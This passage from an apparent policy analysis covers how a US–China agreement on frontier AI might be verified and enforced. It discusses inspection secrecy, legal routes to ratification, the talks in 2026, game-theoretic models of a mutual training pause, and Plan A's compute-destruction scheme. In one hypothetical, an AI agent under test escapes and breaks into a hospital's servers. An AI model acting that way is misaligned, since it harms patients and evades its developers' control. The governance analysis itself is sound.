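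The paper gives no probabilities or dates. Barnett accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and takes this as a reason to act early. But the same argument applies at any time, so it can't show how much governments should pay to keep the option open. It is most persuasive for cheap measures such as a chip register, which would be useful under many kinds of agreement. A Paris-style agreement that asked only for test results and incident reports would need little of this monitoring.

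Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce extinction risks. Both organisations have an interest in showing that a treaty would be enforceable, so their doubts about hidden sites and secret research are more persuasive than their optimism about known sites. Nobody has tested inspections of known sites at scale against a hostile government.

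### When inspection reveals too much

Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but the same access may expose secrets that leave the inspected state weaker in a war or an arms race. Even a state that complies with an agreement may therefore have good reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem has prevented many arms agreements.

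In their model, one state might arm secretly while another watches for cheating. Ignoring the fact that both value future gains less than present ones, the first state won't cheat if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an unsuccessful attempt. S is the most the cheater can lose if the deal collapses, G is how much better off it would be after succeeding than after being punished, and k is what it loses just by trying.

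If λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1, monitoring must detect at least 38% of attempts. If G rises to 50, the minimum rises to 88%. But giving inspectors more access exposes more secrets. Suppose inspections thorough enough to detect more than 60% of attempts would expose so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. An agreement is then possible when G is 30, with a detection rate between 38% and 60%, but not when G is 50.

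Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed whether a state was cheating and nothing else, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This matters for AI because a state that broke an agreement could gain an enormous advantage. Their result assumes that full access would reveal any cheating, which is far from certain for software and research.

They support the theory with several cases. Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s but still obstructed inspectors. Its Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein, so inspecting its work could help his enemies overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers could agree to limit large warships because spies and newspapers could count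 them without inspections.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how careful design can help. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections, which included a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

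AI data centres present a similar problem because the same cluster may serve ordinary customers, scientists and intelligence agencies. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that an inspector checking a training run might also learn how fast a country could mobilise its compute and which facilities do national security work. Better analysis software would help inspectors find both violations and secrets. A government might respond by sharing less data, and its rival would then have more doubts and ask for more access.

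Several remedies could help, though each has limits:

- A neutral inspectorate could see everything and report only whether a country had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies, and the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.
- Better satellites and sensors would reduce the need for access, as satellites did for the first strategic arms agreement in 1972. They can't yet find small data centres reliably.
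- *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests installing single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and building a shared data centre that both sides have verified. The shared centre could process confidential records and reveal only whether they complied with the rules. Countries would first have to build the system and convince each other that it had no hidden functions.
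- Governments could promise less. Daley considers an agreement to declare large training runs without limiting them, which would give each side warning of the other's progress. A country that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to give that warning.

Daley also recommends that rivals test monitoring methods together before they negotiate a treaty. Scientists from several countries did this for the nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades. AI experts would need much shorter rounds of testing, because a method designed for today's training runs might miss the important runs a few years from now.

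No verification method will remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can tolerate. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often they would mistake an earthquake for a test, but the governments had to decide how much risk was acceptable. They never agreed on a number of inspections, and the treaty they signed that year allowed underground tests to continue.

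## Whether the United States and China would accept either regime

In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, Washington and Moscow could argue over whether to allow three inspections or seven because both had already accepted some foreign inspection. Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted foreign inspection of AI. But acceptance is a matter of degree, since a government can take part in an international regime without opening its data centres to inspectors.

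| Degree of acceptance | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Attend talks | Yes, at working level at the UN and at cabinet level with China | Yes, at the UN and with the United States |
| Sign a declaration | Sometimes; it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in 2023 but not the Paris summit statement in 2025 | More often; it signed both |
| Report to other governments | Agreed to a channel for AI incidents, with no public list of what to report | The same |
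| Admit inspectors | No known offer | No known offer |
| Obey an outside ruling | No; it rejects global governance of AI | No sign of it; officials stress sovereignty |

A Paris-style agreement would need the United States and China to accept regular reporting, and a powerful oversight body would need them to accept inspectors and outside rulings as well.

### Why Washington objects to both designs

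Kratsios (2026), who heads the White House science office, stated the American position most bluntly in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He told delegates in New Delhi that a government could put its own people first without joining multilateral schemes that were "purely symbolic" or required it to give up its self-determination.

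Self-written pledges without penalties can be criticized as symbolic, and an inspectorate can be criticized for taking decisions away from national governments. It is hard to avoid both complaints, since any power that makes a pledge less symbolic also reduces a government's control.

Kratsios also draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history to the one OpenAI's founders drew. He sees nuclear power as a source of abundance that the world left unused for decades, and he doesn't want the same to happen to AI. In the speech, he accused forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". When that dialogue met in Geneva five months later, the United States sent a working-level adviser, which kept it informed without committing it to anything.

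Kratsios did support some rules in the speech, including a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, sector-by-sector regulation, and industry-led standards for AI agents. An American government could list all of these in a national pledge without changing any policy. It could therefore easily join a Paris-style agreement on those terms, but its pledge would accomplish very little.

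### How a president could make a binding commitment

If a president did want to bind the United States, there are several legal routes.

| Route | Who must approve | Precedent | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | The Chemical Weapons Convention, by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 | Presidents have withdrawn on their own, as George W. Bush did from a missile defence treaty in 2002 |
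| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority in each chamber | The 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic arms | A president may be able to withdraw, but laws that carry it out remain until Congress repeals them |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | The Paris Agreement | Any later president can withdraw |
| Ordinary statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | The 1998 law that lets chemical weapons inspectors into American plants | Congress can repeal it |

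The United States could join a pledge-and-review regime through an executive agreement. Under existing powers, the president could promise to publish an annual report on frontier AI and send officials to discuss it. The next president could withdraw, as Trump did from the Paris Agreement.

Inspections would almost certainly need Congress's approval, because presidents can't order a private company to let foreign engineers into its data centres on their own authority. Under the 1998 chemical weapons law, inspectors generally need the owner's consent or a warrant. A 1961 law also bars the government from agreeing to limit its armed forces or armaments except by treaty or with authority from Congress. Lawyers could dispute whether a cap on training runs limits armaments, but the case that it does would get stronger as the armed forces came to rely on frontier models.

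A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is hard to win when senators doubt that cheating can be detected. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and doubts about verification were among the main reasons. By then seismologists had decades of experience in detecting explosions, whereas nobody has yet shown that inspectors could find a hidden cluster of AI chips.

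All four routes also depend on Donald Trump until January 2029, because a president has to negotiate and ratify any agreement, and Congress can pass a statute over a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers.

### Worried voters and a bill to ban superintelligence

American voters are more worried about AI than their government's speeches suggest. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

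These figures show demand for caution, but they don't measure support for a treaty. Someone who wants slower development may still object to Chinese inspectors in Virginia. The same person may also support a pause only if China pauses too, which would be an argument for an agreement. Pollsters would have to ask about particular terms to find out whether people would support a treaty.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes much further than any proposal from the executive branch. According to *Reason* magazine in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. After the Democrats' midterm victory, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement,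 meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

A U.S. ban would not restrain developers in China, so opponents could call it unilateral surrender. But it would give American negotiators a law they could ask China to match. A narrower ban might attract more votes but would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to examine research methods as well as chips.

### What China means by global governance

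Chinese officials usually speak approvingly of global AI governance. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported discussions at the UN about creating an international institution for AI. It also called for respect for national sovereignty, and China has continued to promote the two ideas together.

In July 2026 China founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), an announcement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that its headquarters will be in Shanghai and lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to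 establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the number of signatories to at least 34. Of the countries named here, only China is home to a leading frontier developer.

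China has presented the organisation as a place to cooperate on innovation, share the benefits of AI and coordinate rules, not as an inspectorate. For a government in Togo or Laos, help with computing power and training is a good reason to join. But a body made up mainly of countries that want more AI has little reason to restrict China, its host and the member best able to supply AI.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained what China wants from the United States after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that the two countries are to base their relationship on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and gives Wang's definitions:

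- Respect includes accepting each other's sovereignty, social system and core interests.
- Fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage".
- Reciprocity means that neither side stands above the other.

Wang was describing the whole relationship, but his definitions are relevant to AI. Letting an inspector enter a Chinese data centre over Beijing's objections would be hard to reconcile with his definition of respect. His definition of reciprocity rules out an American-led body like the one OpenAI proposed. His definition of fairness is more promising, since a limit that bound both countries equally would stop either from gaining an absolute advantage. China might therefore find a strict but symmetrical agreement easier to accept than a mild one under American leadership.

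China's record on inspections is mixed. It has admitted international inspectors hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it has declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that their arsenals are much larger. It could make the same argument about AI chips.

Once China's leaders decide to join an agreement, ratification is unlikely to stop them. The standing committee of the national legislature approved the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, the same day China and the United States formally joined it. Other countries would worry more about checking whether China complied, since it has no independent courts or free press to help them.

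### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not meet again in that format under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed under Trump, and at the Beijing summit in May 2026 the two countries agreed to start a new round on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The former American officials Chow quotes valued the talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sound reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives China a reason to say less. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, DigiChina's editors described the promise of the new channels for dialogue as "uncertain".

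Asia Times (2026) reported that frontier AI risks and intellectual property protection moved to the top of the agenda for the next summit during the summer. Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest to fear that China was gaining the advantage. They expected more American controls on Chinese AI, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

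The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American effort to set up an incident channel. Including AI in the trade talks gave it regular meetings and the involvement of senior officials, but it also meant that either side could trade AI commitments for concessions on other issues, such as tariffs and farm exports.

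At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They reached an agreement that required neither to change his position. The seventh item in Xinhua's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), creates a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, but sets no limits on development. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the small steps mattered.

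The incident channel is the closest thing the two countries have to a reporting duty. Suppose an AI agent that a Shanghai company is testing breaks into a hospital's servers in Ohio. American investigators trace the attack to China and must decide whether the Chinese government ordered it. A prompt call from Beijing could prevent retaliation. But the company would first have to tell its government, and Chinese officials would then have to admit that a Chinese model had escaped and perhaps reveal what it could do. If the hospital hadn't noticed the attack, those officials would be tempted not to report it.

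*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Silence about the hospital would therefore not clearly break a promise. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

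In a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Regular exchanges of this kind would include some of what pledge and review involves, but neither government would have made a pledge that the other could hold it to.

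Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", but in the same sentence he applied the rule to "any military decisions". A drone could choose and attack a single truck by itself under the first wording but not under the second, which is much broader.

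*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. A foreign inspector also could not easily check compliance, because a software change could quickly remove the step in which a human approves each strike.

### Two accounts of the same agreements

The two governments describe their agreements differently.

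| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | In May, "fairness and reciprocity" | In September, "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" |
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Not in the September list |
| Military AI | Humans must be involved | Not in the report of the Shenzhen meeting |

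The first American phrase comes from The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of that meeting and found that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. Both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". It lets each leader claim a success, but an inspector couldn't enforce a text that means one thing in English and another in Chinese.

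ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes American and Chinese accounts of the incident channel that match almost word for word. Even there, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

The difference over military AI matters more. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report doesn't mention weapons or any agreement about them. Xi's general wording is compatible with Bessent's account, and China may have chosen not to publicise the point. But until Beijing confirms the understanding, the main evidence for it is what an American official told a television channel.

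It is unclear what Trump rejected in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), citing White House press pool reports, says he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", which suggests he meant international rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also interprets his remarks that way.

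If Trump said "robust", he was rejecting strong rules of any kind, including American ones. If he said "globalist", he was repeating Kratsios's position, which allows national laws and perhaps a deal with China alone. Either way, he was rejecting a powerful international body. Both reports also quote him as saying that AI has some bad elements that governments must manage carefully.

### Companies that want to slow down and companies that don't

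Some American developers have asked for more restraint than their government wants. After September's calls for a slowdown, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company can therefore do little alone, so developers who want to slow down have a reason to support an agreement that also binds their rivals.

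AI companies may be taking a legal risk by discussing a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting one. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. A treaty or statute that required restraint would largely remove this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a private bargain.

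Nvidia and Meta have resisted measures that either regime might need. In August 2025 Nvidia argued against putting kill switches and back doors in its chips, mainly on the grounds that hackers could exploit them. Leaving them out would also make it harder to enforce a compute limit through hardware. Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that it went beyond the law. Both companies later signed the voluntary White House Accord, so they seem to object more to outside control than to safety promises.

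Nvidia's influence over China is also shrinking. Its H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence, and Bessent said in November that they had ordered few while China builds its own supply. Monitoring built into American chips would give inspectors little information about clusters that use Chinese ones, so a hardware agreement would need to include Chinese manufacturers too.

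### What other countries can do

The United States and China are seeking support from many of the same countries. In New Delhi, Kratsios promised foreign governments "AI sovereignty" through American technology and offered them help with financing, American technical volunteers and a programme to integrate their own companies into American AI systems. China offers cooperation through its new organisation, and in Shenzhen Xi announced $20 million to support APEC projects, including some on digital technology.

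A country such as Indonesia can accept help from both the United States and China. Neither offer requires it to support limits on frontier AI, and it could lose access if it criticises a supplier. Smaller countries are therefore likely to join a Paris-style agreement, especially one that comes with money and training, but they are poorly placed to criticise the two governments whose pledges would matter most.

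Richer countries have more independence. The EU can already fine American developers that sell in Europe, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, can restrict sales of the machines that chipmakers need. They could put pressure on a country that stayed outside an agreement, though Europe depends on American technology and defence. Even together, they couldn't make the United States or China admit an inspector to a military data centre.

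### Thirteen years to agree to start drafting

The talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly a large group of governments can move on AI. Members of a UN arms convention took up the subject in 2013, and agreed to start developing international rules only on 21 November 2026, in Geneva, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

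If the experts finish on time, governments will have taken 15 years to go from the first discussion to a draft. At that pace, talks on a frontier AI treaty that began today would produce a draft in 2041, whereas Guterres wants a framework within a year.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the convention works by consensus, which lets one reluctant country delay everyone else. Two leaders can move much faster. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI two days before the Geneva decision, but it has no published text, verification or penalty, and agreeing on those takes up much of the time in a long negotiation.

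### The case that acceptance is out of reach

Pessimists can point to what the United States did and said while the two governments were talking. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

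If Washington believes that its lead keeps it safe, it will see any limit that narrows the lead as dangerous. Beijing will see a limit that preserves the lead as an extension of chip controls. Both governments could want less risk from AI and still find no level of restraint that both prefer to racing. So far, they have agreed only on measures that don't restrict their competition. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which probably helps explain why they could reach it.

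Even those agreements depend on the wider relationship between the two countries. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi asked Trump to cooperate on AI and to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan. An inspectorate would have to keep working during a crisis, so talks that either side can cancel are a poor basis for one.

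This argument is persuasive against inspections and binding limits, at least under the present governments, but much weaker against regular reporting. Each country could publish a short annual account of which models it tested, and how, without shrinking anyone's lead or revealing how to build anything.

### The case that acceptance is nearer than it looks

The American position has changed considerably in one year. In February Kratsios dismissed international efforts as symbolic or a threat to self-determination. By September the United States had agreed to exchange views on AI risks with China and set up an incident channel, and by November Bessent counted a joint understanding on military AI among the trip's achievements. Despite its dislike of regulation, the administration also suspended two of Anthropic's models in June, within days of a worrying report.

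Both governments already collect some of the information a first report would contain. Chinese developers must file details of many public AI services with regulators, and American developers can give their government early access to frontier models. A US president could agree to exchange summaries without asking Congress, and Xi could present the exchange as equal treatment between sovereign states.

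A bad scare could also change what the two countries are willing to discuss. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. They agreed on a hotline the following June and signed a partial nuclear test ban in August, after years of fruitless talks. The final test ban negotiations in Moscow took less than two weeks.

But the superpowers could move that fast partly because they left out underground tests and so avoided the argument over inspectors. Both also kept building nuclear weapons. A similar scare over AI might lead to better warnings and a ban on something visible from outside, while frontier training continued. An accident could even make agreement harder if each government blamed the other for it.

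A modest bilateral version of pledge and review therefore looks achievable within a few years. An inspectorate with power over both countries looks unachievable in that time, unless a shock or a change of leaders alters how the two governments see the AI race. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could make progress there without creating a new institution by agreeing on which incidents each country must report and by when.

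## Terms that would make rivals join and comply

The United States and China could exchange reports of AI accidents without much trust, because each would give up little by doing so. A joint pause in frontier training is riskier, because a country that kept its word while the other cheated might fall permanently behind. A pause would therefore have to be self-enforcing, with each side gaining more from keeping the deal than from breaking it.

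### Why two worried countries may still race

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In Gan's main example, each country values its survival at 1 point and control over the most advanced AI at 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half of the control. If one races and the other doesn't respond, the one that races gets all of it. Racing subtracts 0.8 points from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. In a catastrophe, neither country would get any points for survival or control, but the deductions would still apply. The probability of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race.

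A country that pauses alongside its rival therefore has a 90% chance of keeping 3 points, minus a cost of 0.2, for an expected payoff of 2.5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way. Gan's leader and follower are the United States and China here.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | US 2.5, China 2.5 | US 0.6, China 3.2 |
| United States races | US 3.2, China 0.6 | US 1.0, China 1.0 |

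The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments in the example already believe that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe isn't enough to stop them from racing.

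A different set of beliefs can change the game, however. The next table applies Gan's formula to other estimates of the risk.

| Risk if both pause, one races, both race | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | What each country prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 4% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.8 | To race, whatever the other does |
| 10%, 20%, 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | To race, whatever the other does |
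| 10%, 40%, 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | To do the same as the other |
| 10%, 70%, 80% | 2.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.1 | To pause, whatever the other does |

The most important number is the risk when only one country races. If governments put that risk above 34%, breaking out of the deal is worth less to them than a joint pause, and each would comply as long as it was confident that the other would. They would still need monitoring, but mainly for reassurance. Evidence accepted by both governments, such as a dangerous test result that their scientists had reproduced together, might therefore help an agreement more than a penalty clause would.

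But both governments have to change their minds. Fear makes a deal more attractive to a government, but it can also make that government's threat to respond to cheating less believable. If Washington alone came to believe the highest estimates, it would prefer to keep pausing even while China raced, and Beijing could cheat without provoking a response.

### How long a mutual pause could last

Monitoring can make cheating unattractive even if it misses most of it. In Gan's model, both countries pay for a system that has some chance each month of exposing a secret programme. If the system exposes the programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and the cheat gets 1.0 points, the value of an open race, instead of 3.2 for a successful breakout. Complying earns 2.5 points, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the system has about a 32% chance of exposing it in time.

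"In time" means within the response window, which is how long a state has to act after a rival's breakout before the advance becomes decisive. If the follower breaks out, Gan measures the window as the time a secret programme would need to overtake the paused leader, minus any time the leader would need to restart.

Proposition 4 of the paper gives the condition under which both countries could accept the pause and keep it:

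ξ / w ≤ (C − R) / η, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

C is the payoff when both countries pause, R the payoff when both race, and T the payoff from a successful breakout. The response window in months is w, and η is the payoff each country loses to monitoring for one expected finding a month, which Gan sets at 27 points. The left side is the least monitoring that deters a breakout, and the right side is the most a country would accept. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout must therefore take no more from either country than it gains by cooperating.

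Each country gains 1.5 points from a joint pause, so neither would accept the burden of monitoring that produces more than 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, a secret programme would go unnoticed for 18 months on average. That rate would deter cheating only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

If the follower began a secret programme on the first day of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up with the leader. It is only six months behind, but about four fifths of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. Both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that began in month 24 would have 16 times as much compute and would catch up in 5.74 months.

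| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost passes 1.5 points at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though the gap between their AI systems hasn't changed. Gan calls this the agreement's clock, and its speed depends on several things:

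| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

Month 31.8 is also close to the end of the example's three-year pause, when a secret programme could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. Shared safety research makes the pause less risky, which makes cooperation more valuable and a breakout less tempting.

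Closely matched rivals have less time to respond to each other, which is a problem for the United States and China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes the American lead to be about seven months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best Chinese open model only about three months behind the best closed models on the market. Gan calculates that a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute, relying entirely on its own research, would have to be at least 4.9 months behind for a pause to be supportable even on the first day. China has about a fifth of the American capacity in the largest known machines. Copying would slow a follower's final approach, giving the leader more time, but a three-month lead would still leave little time to respond.

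### What the dates depend on

These dates illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also a guess.

Gan's separate simulation of AI development assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe if one country develops AI at full speed, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The 18.9-month result instead uses lower risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, a race carries an 80% risk, and the leader is too afraid of a race to respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the leader's threat to respond credible, and cooperation can be sustained until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the countries have so little to gain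 from pausing that support for the pause ends almost immediately.

Monitoring that deters a breakout may also fail to stop one. With the cheapest monitoring that deters, a country that tried to cheat anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That is acceptable if leaders calculate as the model assumes, but not if one of them is reckless or misinformed. Even at the start, keeping the chance of success below 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

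Gan's model leaves out the risk that inspections expose military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman say is why arms control is rare. If the model included that risk, each country would accept less monitoring and the pause would end sooner. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm.

The definition of a decisive advance is just as important. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake a leader that waited out the full three years, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts, in month 39.6. A temporary lead is decisive only if the country can use it while it lasts, for example to disable its rival's data centres.

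The direction of the result is more robust than the dates. If compute keeps accumulating during a pause, the same inspections protect each country a little less every month. To compensate, negotiators could require faster detection as time passes, schedule an earlier restart or limit the supply of new chips.

### Plan A's five-year pause

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, its proposal for how the United States and China could avoid a race to superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI 2040* that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier (AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* site). According to Gan, development pauses at the level of top human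 experts in 2035 and restarts in 2040.

A pause that began in January 2035 would need to hold for 60 months, until January 2040. Under Gan's main assumptions, it would lose support in July 2036. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it into the second half of 2037 or somewhat later, but not to 2040.

Plan A's own compute forecast is more favorable to it than Gan's example, in which compute grows fourfold each year. Plan A forecasts growth by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. Rerunning Gan's equations at the middle of that range gives roughly four years of support, if the follower still needs 12 months to catch up at the start. But Plan A also makes the countries more alike by publishing research and letting others catch up, which would shorten the response window.

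Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* focuses on the compute that would build up before and during a pause in software progress. It puts the start of the pause at about 2030 and estimates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or a day if it collapsed in 2040. It would then be far too optimistic to assume that rivals had months to respond.

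Plan A proposes enforcing compliance through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would place nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted permission from China. China's data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement. If either country cheated, the other could destroy its data centres and withhold permission for its chips.

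Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and the American robot industry, and the United States would retaliate in kind. China's loss would be certain and enormous, and the American project might already have copied its best model elsewhere. The threat therefore fails Gan's condition for credibility, because China would do better by not carrying it out.

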